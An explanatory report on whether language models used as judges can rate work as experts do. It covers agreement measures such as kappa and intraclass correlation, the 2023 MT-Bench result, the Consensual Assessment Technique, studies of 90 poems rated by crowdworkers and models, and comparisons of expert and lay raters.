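# Can a language model judge work as experts do? What validation against a live expert panel would require

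## What does it mean to say that a model judges as well as an expert?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write and grade writing. A model asked to mark a poem out of ten will give a mark, usually with reasons. This report calls a language model used this way a *model judge*; researchers mostly call it "LLM-as-a-judge". They began using model judges because human judges are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures, which count the words a text shares with a reference answer, work badly when many different answers would be acceptable.

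*From Generation to Judgment* (2024), a survey of the field, divides a model judge's tasks into scoring one work alone, comparing two, and ranking a longer set. The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of works, so scoring 100 poems takes 100 judgments, but comparing every pair takes 4,950. However, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, warned that single scores can miss small differences between two works and may change when the judge's underlying model does.

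Model judges mostly grade the output of other models. They are often used in medicine, where Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 studies in which models graded work such as clinical notes, diagnostic reasoning and answers to medical questions. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) covered 49 articles. About three quarters of them used the judge only for evaluation, but three used its scores to train a second model to produce whatever the judge rated highly. If the judge rated poor work highly, the second model would learn to produce poor work.

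### Four claims behind one sentence

The claim that a model judges as well as an expert can rest on four different findings. It is confusing partly because "expert" sometimes means the people who made the works and sometimes the people who judge them.

A study may show that a model can tell professional work from amateur work. The experts in such a study made the work, and no expert need have judged any of it. The contrast is also often coarse. Success shows that the model detects some difference between the two groups, which could be quality or something correlated with it, such as polish or choice of subject.

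A study may instead show that the model agrees with *lay raters*, people without training in the field, such as crowdworkers or students who take part for course credit. That makes the model a good substitute for lay raters. Whether it could also replace experts depends on how closely the two groups agree, and in some fields they hardly agree at all.

A model *beats* lay raters if, when both rate the same works, its ratings are closer to some reference. The claim therefore depends on the reference, which may be a *proxy ground truth*, a stand-in for expert judgement such as where a poem appeared. A study of 90 poems, described in the next section, used this proxy. Even with a good reference, lay raters may be a low bar. If they correlate with experts at 0.2 and the model correlates at 0.4, the model clearly beats them but is still far below a second expert who correlates at 0.8.

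Finally, a study may show that the model agrees with experts about as well as they agree with each other, and only this result shows expert-level judgement. To show it, researchers need a *live expert panel*, meaning several practitioners who rate the same works as the model, independently and blind, for the study itself. They also need to measure how closely one expert matches the others. This figure is called the *human ceiling*, because it isn't sensible to require a model to agree with experts more than they agree with each other.

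*MA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of operational planning, includes a small test of this kind. Four planners with professional military education graded the same 190 items as the model judge, using the same information. Pairs of planners agreed at an average kappa of 0.43 (a measure explained below, on which 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). The model's average kappa with the four planners was 0.40, so it agreed with them nearly as well as they agreed with one another. However, the items came from only ten briefs, and the planners split two against two on 26 of the items.

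### Reliability and validity

Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilos too high. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it five times and sees 72 each time. The scale is *reliable* because it gives the same reading under the same conditions, but its readings are not *valid* because they don't match the person's true weight. A second scale with the same error would agree with the first perfectly.

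Raters can also agree with one another without being right. Kaufman and Baer (2012), in *Beyond New and Appropriate*, a review of who should judge creativity, imagined a crowd of non-experts who all agree that *Twilight* is the best film of the millennium. Their agreement would not establish how good the film is.

A model judge can give consistent verdicts that are consistently wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports results for 21 model judges on standard tests. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, scored 0.992 out of 1 for repeating its own verdicts, but it also had the worst position bias of the group. When every pair was shown in both orders, its rate of choosing the first-placed answer was 19 percentage points away from an even split.

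Adding more models to the panel may not help. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, three model judges agreed with each other far more than three human annotators did on how comprehensive the reasoning was (coefficients of 0.41 and 0.09). But each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. Some of that weakness must come from the human scores, since the average of three people who barely agree is a poor standard to measure against. Still, the models plainly did not agree with each other because they shared the humans' view.

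The scale's error can be fixed by subtracting two, but a judge that responds to the wrong feature is harder to fix. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) tested seven model judges on texts with small edits, some affecting only the register and some the substance of a claim. The judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for staying steady when the register changed, but only 0.319 for responding when the substance changed.

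### How researchers measure agreement

*Percentage agreement* is the share of works on which two judges give the same verdict. If an editor and a model each mark ten poems "accept" or "reject" and match on eight, they agree 80% of the time. But some matches happen by chance. Suppose the editor and the model each accept 10 poems out of 100, but only 2 of the same ones. They still agree on 84 poems, because both reject 82. Two people who each accepted one poem in ten at random would be expected to agree on 82 (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82).

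*Cohen's kappa* takes out the free part:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the editor and the model, kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.11, which is close to zero. If each had accepted half the poems and they had still agreed on 84, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and kappa 0.68. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) gives the customary labels of "moderate" for a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6 and "substantial" for anything higher. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha extend the correction for chance to three or more judges.

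For scores and rankings, researchers often use the *Spearman rank correlation*, which runs from −1 (opposite order) through 0 to 1 (same order). If an expert ranks five poems 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and a model ranks the same poems 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, two neighbouring pairs have swapped places and the correlation is 0.8. The correlation depends only on order, so a model that gives every poem three marks too many can still score 1.

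*Coefficient alpha* (Cronbach's alpha, which is unrelated to Krippendorff's) measures how reliable the average rating of a group is, and it rises with the size of the group. If any two raters correlate at 0.3, alpha is 0.56 for the average of three raters, 0.81 for ten and 0.98 for a hundred, even though the individual raters are no better. Kaufman and Baer report that when students rated poems, alpha was 0.58 for groups of ten and 0.94 for all 106 students, but the students' ratings correlated with experts' ratings at only 0.22. A high alpha from a large group is therefore weak evidence that any one member is reliable, and no evidence that the ratings are valid.

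The *intraclass correlation* is similar to alpha, but its "absolute agreement" form also penalises differences in level. If one rater gives three poems 2, 4 and 6 and another gives them 4, 6 and 8, alpha is a perfect 1, but this form of the intraclass correlation for a single rater is 0.67 because the second rater always gives two more marks.

All these figures depend on the works as well as the judges. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had a model check short science answers against ten-item checklists whose correct verdicts were known in advance. A version of coefficient alpha for yes/no items was 0.52 both for the model's verdicts, about 5% of which were wrong, and for the correct verdicts. In simulations with a fixed error rate, making the answers more varied in quality raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68, so it doesn't measure the judge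 alone.

### The 2023 result

Much of the confidence in model judges goes back to a report by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human judges more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with one another. Researchers still cite this figure, for example as background in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach.

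The figure comes mainly from MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including creative writing, mathematics and coding. Six models answered every question, and judges saw two answers side by side and picked the better one or called a tie. The human judges were 58 "expert-level" labelers, mostly graduate students, from more than ten universities, who were paid $20 for every 20 questions. Zheng and colleagues counted them as experts because they considered graduate students more skilled than the average crowdworker.

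That is probably true, but it doesn't make the labelers experts in the fields of the work they judged. Each labeler judged at least 20 questions drawn at random, so labelers were not matched to questions in their own fields. A chemistry student who compares two travel blog posts, for example, is a lay rater of travel writing. On questions close to their own studies, some of the 58 labelers would count as *quasi-experts*, people with some training in a field but no professional standing in it. The paper's other source of votes, the Chatbot Arena website, was open to anyone.

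With ties left out, GPT-4 agreed with a human on the first part of each question 85% of the time and two humans agreed 81% of the time, while random votes would have agreed 50% of the time. With ties counted, the figures fall to 66% and 63%, against 33% for random votes. Correcting for chance as kappa does gives GPT-4 roughly 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. Norman and colleagues found a similar gap on MT-Bench with newer judges, which had about 85% agreement but a kappa near 0.48. They attribute the whole gap to chance, but their percentage leaves out ties and their kappa seems to include them, so ties probably explain much of it.

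The lead of 85 to 81 also doesn't mean that GPT-4 judged better than the people did, because siding with the majority is enough to produce a lead, as Zheng and colleagues explain in an appendix. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, so human agreement is one third, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (2026) reports a similar result with real experts (kappa 0.59 between model and expert, 0.48 between two experts) and sensibly describes it as "alignment with a noisy panel, not superiority to it".

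Agreement also depended on how hard the choice was. GPT-4 and the humans agreed about 70% of the time when the models were closely matched, and nearly always when one model was far better. The 2023 result is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 could stand in for educated general readers of chatbot answers, especially when the answers differed a lot. It has no bearing on whether GPT-4 could stand in for an expert such as a poet or a physician.

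### The Consensual Assessment Technique

Psychologists who study creativity also faced this problem, because a collage or a short story has no answer key. In 1982 Teresa Amabile proposed the *Consensual Assessment Technique* (CAT), in which experts rate a batch of works for creativity and researchers pool the ratings.

*Expertise, Domains, and the Consensual Assessment Technique* (Kaufman, Baer and Cole, 2009) sets out rules for having experts judge creative work. Each expert works alone, without discussing the task with the others. The researchers give the experts no criteria or training, so they rely on their own sense of what is creative in their field. They rate each work relative to the others in the batch, not against an absolute standard. The researchers also don't tell them who made each work. In the 2009 study, which used stories by 205 students, each sheet carried only a participant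 number. Panels run this way usually reach a reliability of 0.80 to 0.90, depending on their size.

The CAT gives experts no rubric and no contact with one another, so if they agree, the most likely reason is their shared field. With a shared rubric, they might agree only because they had read the same instructions. Kaufman and colleagues therefore treat even a short calibration session as a departure from the method. Model judges commonly work from a rubric in the prompt, as Li and colleagues found in healthcare, so a difference between such a judge's ratings and a CAT panel's could come from the instructions as well as from the judges.

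The CAT's validity depends on who the raters are. Kaufman and Baer argue that it copies the way prize committees work, and that only another panel of experts can overrule a panel of experts. When lay raters disagree with the experts, the experts' view stands, however well the lay raters agree among themselves. One could object that this makes experts right by definition. In their critical review, *A scattered CAT*, Cseh and Jeffries describe the technique in nearly those terms: sufficient agreement among experts defines how creative a work is, relative to the sample and to its time and place. Kaufman and Baer concede that experts can miss work that breaks the rules of their field. The objection matters little here, because "this model judges as experts do" is a claim about experts, and it can be true or false whether or not they are right about art.

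Kaufman and colleagues also set two conditions that lay raters must meet before they can replace experts. The raters must agree well with one another, and their ratings must correlate highly with the experts'. The correlation must be about 0.90 for relying on the score of a single work, but can be somewhat lower for only comparing groups. A researcher could hold a model judge to both conditions.

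## What have studies of poems by professionals and amateurs shown?

Two linked studies used the same 90 poems, some by professionals and some by beginners. Untrained people rated them in the first study and language models in the second. Neither study had poets or editors rate the poems, and both used where a poem had appeared as a proxy for its quality.

### The lay raters preferred the beginners

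Lamb, Brown and Clarke (2015), in *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation*, set out to test four questionnaires that researchers had proposed for measuring the creativity of computer programs. They reasoned that a useful questionnaire should at least give professionals' poems higher scores than beginners'.

They collected contemporary poems in English, each 5 to 20 lines long, in three tiers of 30. The top tier came from *Poetry*, a long-established magazine that publishes some of the most acclaimed poets. The middle tier came from 15 online magazines that paid $5 to $10 a poem. The bottom tier came from the newcomers' section of an online critique forum, where one moderator called a poem "dreadfully bad beginner's doggerel". They excluded any forum poem that a moderator had praised.

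The lay raters were crowdworkers in the United States. They saw six texts at a time with one of the four questionnaires, and each poem received 20 responses per questionnaire. *TwitSong* (Lamb, 2018), a thesis that retells the study, reports 1,280 participants. There were also exactly 1,280 six-text batches, and one person could take several, so there may have been fewer people.

The raters scored each poem from −4 to +4 on nine criteria by agreeing or disagreeing with statements such as "This is a high quality poem". The forum poems averaged 1.40 for quality, the small-magazine poems 0.67 and the *Poetry* poems 0.23. The raters also liked the forum poems more and thought their authors more skilled. However, they found the *Poetry* poems more novel, with an average of 0.96 compared with 0.49 for the forum poems.

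The size of the effect is uncertain. Two questionnaires used the same two statements, one to measure "quality" and the other to measure "value". The forum poems led by 1.17 points on quality but by only 0.55 on value, and the 0.55-point lead was not statistically significant.

Careless rating can't explain the pattern, because random answers would have given all three tiers about the same score. Lamb and colleagues suspected that the *Poetry* poems were too hard for untrained readers, so they ran a second experiment with 20 children's poems, half by established authors such as Shel Silverstein and half by amateurs. The preference for amateur work disappeared. The professional poems averaged 0.77 on quality and the amateur ones 0.08, but that difference was not significant either, and the team calculated that they would have needed hundreds of poems to confirm one. They concluded that lay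 raters who called a poem novel probably meant that they found it difficult.

Ten years later, Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?*, calculated Spearman correlations between the same ratings and the order of the tiers. The correlation for quality was −0.33, so the lay raters tended to rank the poems in the reverse order of the tiers. The correlation for liking was lower, at −0.45, and the one for novelty was the highest, at +0.38.

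### Four experiments with two models

Sawicki and colleagues gave the 90 poems to Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o, two of the strongest models of early 2024. They based their method on the Consensual Assessment Technique, though they acknowledge that a study without human experts doesn't strictly follow it.

In the first experiment, the models were given one poem at a time and labelled it "Good", "Medium" or "Bad". The prompt defined the labels by venue, so a "Good" poem was one that the foremost English-language poetry journal would publish. Claude labelled 54 of the 90 poems correctly (60%) and GPT-4o labelled 47 correctly (52%). Random guessing would get about 30 right.

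The models rarely labelled a poem bad. GPT-4o used that label for only 11 poems, all of them from the forum, and so placed the other 19 forum poems too high. A version of GPT-4 from November 2023 never used it. Sawicki (2025), in *The Digital Muse*, a doctoral thesis that includes the same experiments, suggests that developers had trained the models to avoid harsh criticism. Another version of GPT-4, from April 2024, tended to rate poems too high and got only 38% of the labels right, but it kept the poems in roughly the right order. Its labels correlated with the tiers at 0.57, the same as Claude's.

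The second experiment put all 90 poems in a single prompt, in ten different random orders. The model was asked to rate each poem from 1 to 5, using the whole scale, and list the poems from best to worst. GPT-4o produced a complete list in only 3 of 20 attempts, so the team ran this experiment with Claude alone. The correlation for quality was 0.57, no higher than when Claude judged the poems one at a time.

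For the third experiment, the team made 100 batches of 15 poems, drawing five at random from each tier, and gave the models the same instructions as before. They averaged each poem's results over all its batches and ranked the 90 poems by that average. The correlation for quality rose to 0.87 for Claude and 0.82 for GPT-4o.

The fourth experiment tested reliability. Each model judged one of the batches ten times, at a setting that makes its answers vary from run to run. The intraclass correlation was between 0.90 and 0.99 on all five criteria (quality, creativity, innovativeness, similarity and "poeticness").

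### Why small batches and positions helped

Ranking 15 poems forces a model to judge some worse than others, whereas a model that labels poems one at a time can call them all "Medium". Ranking 90 poems also forces a choice, but the models handled the long prompt badly, and some of their lists left poems out or repeated them.

Each poem also appeared in 9 to 25 batches, about 17 on average, and was compared with different poems each time, so a low rank in one unusually strong batch had little effect on its average. In the 90-poem experiment, each poem had only ten judgments. The team didn't test how much of the improvement came from shorter prompts and how much from the extra judgments.

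The figures of 0.87 and 0.82 are based on each poem's position in the list, with 15 points for first place and 1 for last. Positions carry more information than marks, because 15 poems can't have 15 different marks on a five-point scale. In one of the repeated runs, Claude gave 11 of the 15 poems the lowest mark for creativity. It still ranked them in order, and it put the five forum poems in the last five places.

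But using positions instead of marks helped only a little. For quality, Claude's correlation was already 0.85 with marks, and GPT-4o's rose from 0.77 with marks to 0.82 with positions. For creativity, GPT-4o did slightly worse with positions (0.72) than with marks (0.77).

### What a correlation of 0.87 means here

After ranking the 90 poems, Sawicki and colleagues replaced each one with its tier. They compared this list with a perfect one, in which the 30 *Poetry* poems come first, then the 30 small-magazine poems, then the 30 forum poems. With the tiers numbered 1 to 3, the correlation simplifies to:

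correlation = 1 − D / 120

D is the sum of the squared errors. A poem in the correct third of the list adds 0, a poem one third away adds 1, and a poem two thirds away adds 4. A correlation of 0.87 corresponds to a D of 16, so Claude put at most 16 of the 90 poems in the wrong third. For GPT-4o, D was 22.

A judge who recognised every forum poem but could not tell which of the others came from *Poetry* would put the 30 forum poems last and order the remaining 60 at random. About half of the 60 would land in the wrong third, so D would be about 30 and the correlation 0.75. A judge can therefore get most of the way from 0 to 0.87 without being able to tell an acclaimed poem from a merely publishable one.

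The average positions suggest the real models were somewhere between this judge and a perfect one. Perfect separation would give the three tiers average scores of 13, 8 and 3. Claude's averages for quality were 11.65, 9.06 and 3.33. It placed the forum poems almost perfectly, but its gap between the top two tiers was 2.6 points, about half the 5 points that perfect separation would give. GPT-4o's gap was 2.0 points. The wide spacing between tiers makes a high correlation easier to reach.

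The correlation also doesn't measure order within a tier, although a prize judge mostly has to choose between good poems. If Claude had ranked the 30 *Poetry* poems in the reverse of the order a panel of poets would choose, its score would still have been 0.87. Sawicki and colleagues acknowledge that they have no ranking within the tiers to test against.

People with some training may find this difficult too. Lamb had seven quasi-experts, graduate students in experimental digital media, rate 30 poems that people had made with computers or computers had generated. The intraclass correlation of their ratings was only 0.18. It rose to 0.73 for the seven highest-rated and seven lowest-rated poems alone, and a check with randomly reshuffled ratings showed that selecting the extremes would not by itself have produced this rise. The students agreed about the best and worst poems but not about the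 ones in between. The result may not carry over to *Poetry*, because the poems were unusual and the judges were not established poets. Still, a model that scores 0.87 across three distant tiers could score far lower on 30 poems of similar quality, and so could a human expert.

### Is publication venue a fair substitute for expert judgement?

Lamb and colleagues assumed that magazine editors are experts and that their choices reflect how creative a poem is. They called this debatable, since editors have their own tastes and biases, but acceptable for their purpose. Sawicki and colleagues defended the assumption by comparing poems with computer science papers. Researchers generally expect a paper in a prestigious journal to be better than one from a mid-level conference, and an unreviewed paper to be worse than either. They treat venue as a rough guide even though they disagree about individual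 papers.

This is a reasonable defence of venue as a guide to averages. A typical *Poetry* poem is probably better, by the standards of most poets, than a typical poem that forum moderators declined to praise. But venue is not a substitute for a live expert panel, because no editor compared these 90 poems with one another. The editors of *Poetry* chose 30 and may never have seen the other 60. Venue also doesn't show how strongly they preferred one poem to another, or whether other editors would have made the same choices.

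Poems from different venues also differ in ways other than quality. Some of the small magazines specialised in one genre or subject (one was called *Astropoetica*), so subject matter could help a judge to separate the middle tier from the top. The bottom tier may have been even easier to identify. Lamb prints a sample poem from each tier. The one from *Poetry* is free verse about clouds and flying. The one from the forum, "On Dieing", rhymes, spells heaven as "heavn" and writes "i" for "I", so a judge could tell these two apart by spelling alone.

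Sawicki argues that the sharp fall in scores from the middle tier to the bottom confirms that the models detected poor craft, such as forced rhymes and clichés, and didn't just react to formatting or length. But the scores would fall just as sharply if the models were reacting to spelling and layout. A researcher could correct the spelling and punctuation of the forum poems and run the experiment again to tell the two explanations apart.

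The models may also have seen the poets' names. The prompts for the second and third experiments ask for a list of each poem's author and title, which the models could give only if they had received that information. Yet in the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2025) that accompanies the published paper, Sawicki and colleagues state that the models did not know who wrote the poems. Perhaps the team used invented names. The original names would have been a strong clue, because forum members posted under screen names (the author of "On Dieing" was "AsILiveAndBreathe"). But names can't explain the whole result, because the 90-poem prompt had the same format and reached only 0.57 for quality.

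The *Poetry* poems date from 2013 and 2014 and are freely available online. Sawicki considers it highly probable that both models saw them in training, and accepts that some of the high scores may come from recognising a published text. Such scores would reflect an editor's decision to publish the poem rather than the model's own judgement of it. Sawicki kept the old poems because new ones would have ruled out a direct comparison with the lay raters. It's hard to say how much recognition matters. *Sonnet or Not, Bot?* (2024), which tested whether models could identify poetic forms, looked for an effect of memorised poems and got inconclusive results.

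In the thesis, Sawicki describes the study as a test of whether models can identify "institutional markers of quality". This description is more accurate than the paper's summary, which calls the models viable tools for "accurately assessing poetry".

### The comparison with lay raters

In the abstract of the published version, Sawicki and colleagues compare Claude's 0.87 with the lay raters' best result, 0.38. That 0.38 is for novelty, a word the lay raters probably used to mean difficulty. On quality, Claude's result was 0.87 and the lay raters' was −0.33.

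That makes the model's lead look even larger, but it also shows how little the lead proves. A random shuffle of the poems would score about 0 and would beat the lay raters on quality. The lay raters could clearly tell the tiers apart but preferred the lower ones, so reversing their ranking by liking would score +0.45, higher than their best result.

The people and the models also followed different procedures. The lay raters saw six texts at a time, in no fixed mix of tiers, and didn't have to rank them or use the whole scale. Claude's correlation for quality rose from 0.57 to 0.87 when the procedure changed, so lay raters might also have given clearer results with balanced batches and forced ranking. But those changes probably wouldn't have made their correlation positive, because a poor procedure adds noise, which pulls a correlation towards zero but doesn't usually turn it negative.

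So the models' ratings were much closer to editors' choices than the lay raters' were. This result matters for researchers who would otherwise pay crowdworkers to rate poems, but it doesn't show how the models compare with regular readers of contemporary poetry or with poets.

### Opposite questions, same answer

Sawicki and colleagues describe one of the five criteria, similarity, as the reversal of another, innovativeness. The models scored a poem high on innovativeness if it was not like other poems they had "seen before", and high on similarity if it closely resembled others they had read.

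A judge who applied both definitions would produce two lists in opposite orders. A poem that came first for innovativeness, with 15 points, would come last for similarity, with 1 point. The two scores would always add up to 16, so it's possible to work out what Claude's similarity scores should have been:

| Claude 3 Opus, average position score | *Poetry* | Small magazines | Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
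| Innovativeness | 10.83 | 9.02 | 4.26 |
| Similarity, if it were the exact opposite | 5.17 | 6.98 | 11.74 |
| Similarity, actual result | 11.22 | 8.63 | 4.13 |

Claude ranked the *Poetry* poems highest for both innovativeness and similarity to other poems. In Sawicki's fuller results, its ratings correlated with the tiers at 0.70 for innovativeness and 0.83 for similarity, though the similarity correlation should have been close to −0.70. GPT-4o's correlations were 0.75 and 0.70. On average, then, the models rated the professional poems as least similar to other poems when asked about innovativeness, but most similar when asked about similarity.

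One explanation is that the models' scores reflected a general judgment of each poem's quality, whatever the question. Human raters do this too, and psychologists call it a halo effect. The prompts may have encouraged it by asking for a list from the highest score to the lowest, which resembles a request to list the best poems first.

The models might instead have scored "similar to other poems" as if it meant "like real poetry". A *Poetry* poem could then score high on similarity because it resembles published verse, and high on innovativeness because its images are fresh. Recognition could also have raised similarity scores, since a poem in the training data is similar to text the model was trained on. The models were also least consistent on similarity, where the intraclass correlation for a single run was between 0.47 and 0.71, compared with at least 0.67 for every other criterion. This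 may be because their interpretation of the question varied from run to run.

The lay raters did better on nearly the same pair of questions. They rated the *Poetry* poems as the most novel and least typical, and the forum poems as the least novel and most typical. Across individual poems, however, the two ratings had a correlation of about zero, whereas true opposites would have a strongly negative one. The lay raters' scores for skill and for understanding of poetry correlated at 0.99, which suggests that they showed a halo effect too.

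Sawicki and colleagues count the results for both criteria as agreement with the ground truth. It would be better to treat the similarity result as a failed check. If a model ranks the poems the same way on opposite questions, its scores for "creativity" or "innovativeness" can't show that it was judging those qualities in particular. The five criteria seem to measure one thing, which could be quality, professional style or familiarity.

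### One judge asked ten times

The reliability figures need similar caution because they measure agreement among ten runs of the same model, Claude. Sawicki and colleagues compare their intraclass correlations of 0.90 to 0.99 with the 0.7 to 0.9 that researchers expect from panels of human experts, and the checklist describes the repeated runs as simulating "a panel of independent raters". But any peculiarity in Claude's judgments would show up in all ten runs, whereas the peculiarities of ten poets would differ.

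The figures are also for the average of ten runs, which raises them. On similarity, GPT-4o's marks had an intraclass correlation of 0.48 for a single run and 0.90 for the average of ten. Most of the other single-run figures were above 0.75, so the models were fairly consistent even without averaging.

All ten runs used the same 15 poems, which seem to have been an easy batch. For creativity, Claude's average positions put all five *Poetry* poems first, all five small-magazine poems next and all five forum poems last. But across all 100 batches, its correlation for creativity was only 0.72. Going by Zhu's simulations, a batch of more similar poems would probably have given lower figures.

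### What has happened since

Nobody seems to have published a study that reruns the 90 poems with a current model or has poets or editors rate them. Models have improved greatly since early 2024, and a new one might well score above 0.87. But a higher score would only show closer agreement with where the poems were published, and a newer model is at least as likely to have seen the *Poetry* poems in training.

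Sawicki then had the same two models compare human poems with AI-written ones. The models rated some of the AI poems as highly as certain tiers of human poetry, or higher. However, the two models had significantly different biases, and Sawicki suspects they may favour features typical of machine-written text. A model that sorts human poems into the right tiers may therefore still be a poor judge of AI poems, and Sawicki concludes that literary experts need to check the high scores.

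The models' judgments of the human poems have also yet to be compared with those of experts. Sawicki and colleagues leave this to future research and suggest trying it with poetry competitions and editorial decisions. In the thesis, Sawicki adds that the models might do worse there because expert critics may value transgressive or avant-garde work, which a model that has learned to favour probable, coherent text might mark down.

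## How far do experts and lay raters differ on the same work?

The lay raters who scored the 90 poems tended to reverse the order of the venues, but no poets scored those poems. To measure how far lay and expert judgement differ, researchers need both groups to rate the same works.

### Ten poets and 106 students

In *A Comparison of Expert and Nonexpert Raters Using the Consensual Assessment Technique*, Kaufman, Baer and colleagues (2008) collected 205 poems by college students. Each student had about ten minutes to write a "SciFaiku", a three-line poem like a haiku on a science fiction theme. Ten published poets and 106 other students then rated the poems for creativity from 1 to 6. The two groups' average scores correlated at only 0.216.

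Perhaps the students just rated carelessly. Their coefficient alpha was 0.935 and the poets' was 0.832, but there were over ten times as many students. The *Spearman-Brown formula* shows how much the size of a group matters:

group reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of raters and r is the reliability of a single rater, which is roughly the correlation between any two of them. Turned round, the formula gives the reliability of one rater from that of the group:

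r = group reliability / (k − (k − 1) × group reliability)

The reliability of one poet's ratings is 0.832 / (10 − 9 × 0.832), or 0.33. For one student, it is 0.935 / (106 − 105 × 0.935), or 0.12. Matching the reliability of the ten poets would take about 37 students.

So individual students were much less consistent than individual poets. But this doesn't explain the low correlation between the groups, because averaging over 106 students removes most of the inconsistency. A second formula, the *correction for attenuation*, estimates what the correlation would be if both averages were free of noise:

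corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of group A × reliability of group B)

For the poems, the corrected correlation is 0.216 / √(0.832 × 0.935), or about 0.24. The poets' and students' average ratings would therefore barely agree even with unlimited raters in each group. With 204 poems, sampling error means the uncorrected correlation could plausibly be as high as 0.34, but that would correct to only 0.39. The students had a fairly stable shared view of the poems that differed from the poets'.

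The two formulas together also predict that one student's ratings would correlate with one poet's at about 0.05 (0.24 × √(0.33 × 0.12)), whereas two poets' ratings would correlate at 0.33.

The students also gave higher scores, averaging 4.47 compared with the poets' 3.09. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the poets had higher standards because they usually read better poems. However, the paper lists a highest student average of 6.88 on a scale that stops at 6, so there is a mistake in the scores or the reporting. The correlation would be the same if the students had used a longer scale, but the comparison of averages is unreliable.

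### The gap depends on the work and the raters

In a 2009 study, Kaufman and colleagues had ten published writers and 106 students rate 203 short stories. The students' number and ages exactly match those in the poetry study, so they were probably the same people. This time the writers' and students' average ratings correlated at 0.71, or 0.77 after correction for noise.

The students agreed with one another slightly less about stories than about poems. For stories, the reliability of a single student's ratings was 0.10, compared with 0.55 for a single writer's. So the students' closer match with the experts on stories did not come from closer agreement among themselves.

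Kaufman and colleagues suggest that lay raters do better on fiction than on poetry because more people read fiction. This is plausible, but the stories were also longer than the three-line poems, which gave all the raters more to judge. The writers also agreed with one another more than the poets did.

The 0.71 also depends on having over a hundred students. In *Furious Activity vs. Understanding*, Baer, Cropley and colleagues (2013) drew 100 random samples of ten students from the same ratings. The samples' correlations with the writers ranged from 0.22 to 0.76 and averaged 0.56, close to the 0.54 that the two formulas predict. The team also had the stories rated by 41 quasi-experts, who were English teachers, trainee teachers and students who did research on creativity. Their average correlated with the writers' at 0.89, just below the standard of 0.90 for relying on the score of a single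 work.

Kaufman, Gentile and Baer (2005), in *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same Way?*, compared gifted high-school writers with creative writers, teachers and cognitive psychologists. The table adds their results, along with older findings on films and collages that Baer and colleagues and Kaufman and colleagues report:

| Works | Experts | Compared with | Correlation |
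|---|---|---|---|
| Short poems | 10 poets | 106 students | 0.22 |
| Poems | Writers, teachers and psychologists | Gifted high-school writers | 0.78 |
| Short stories | 10 writers | 106 students | 0.71 |
| Short stories | 10 writers | 10 students (average of 100 samples) | 0.56 |
| Short stories | 10 writers | 41 quasi-experts | 0.89 |
| Short stories | Writers, teachers and psychologists | Gifted high-school writers | 0.77 |
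| Films | Critics | Students | 0.43 |
| Films | Critics | Users of a film website | 0.72 |
| Collages by children | Artists | Psychologists | 0.44 |

In the two rows for poems, the gifted teenagers, who had no professional standing, agreed with experts far better than the college students did. The studies used different poems and different kinds of expert, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, they suggest that people can learn to judge poems roughly as experts do, well before becoming experts themselves. The film results fit this, since people who rate films on a website for fun agreed with the critics much more closely than the students did.

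Some training may not be enough in technical fields. When Baer and colleagues asked people to rate the creativity of mousetraps, first-year engineering students' ratings correlated at 0.96 with those of psychology students but at only 0.52 with those of professional engineers. However, the 0.52 is very weak evidence because there were only five mousetraps, and with so few items a correlation has to reach about 0.88 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

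### Trained writers and general readers on AI prose

In these studies, experts and lay raters ranked the works differently, but it's hard to tell from a correlation what they disagreed about. A recent experiment tested something simpler, whether readers preferred a human passage or an AI one.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers, nearly all from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing (MFAs). The writers imitated 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task from the same instructions, which included 20 sample excerpts. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages in pairs, without knowing which was which. Writers never judged their own passages.

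Baer and colleagues give an MFA candidate as an example of a quasi-expert, so one could question whether these 28 were experts. But nearly all had published fiction in literary magazines, and some had book contracts.

For writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13 for the trained writers and 1.82 for the general readers. A ratio below 1 means that readers favoured the human passages, and a ratio above 1 means that they favoured the AI ones. Each ratio divides the odds that readers chose the AI passage by the odds that they chose the human one. Because they had to choose one or the other, this equals the square of the ordinary odds of choosing the AI passage. A ratio of 0.13 therefore means that the trained writers chose the AI passage about 27% of the time, preferring the human passages by nearly three to one. Reading 0.13 as ordinary odds would overstate that preference as nearly eight to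 one.

The team then fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further, on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. This changed the result:

| Approximate share of choices that went to the AI passage | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted models, writing quality | 27% | 57% |
| Prompted models, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Fine-tuned models, writing quality | 58% | 70% |
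| Fine-tuned models, closeness to the author's style | 74% | 80% |

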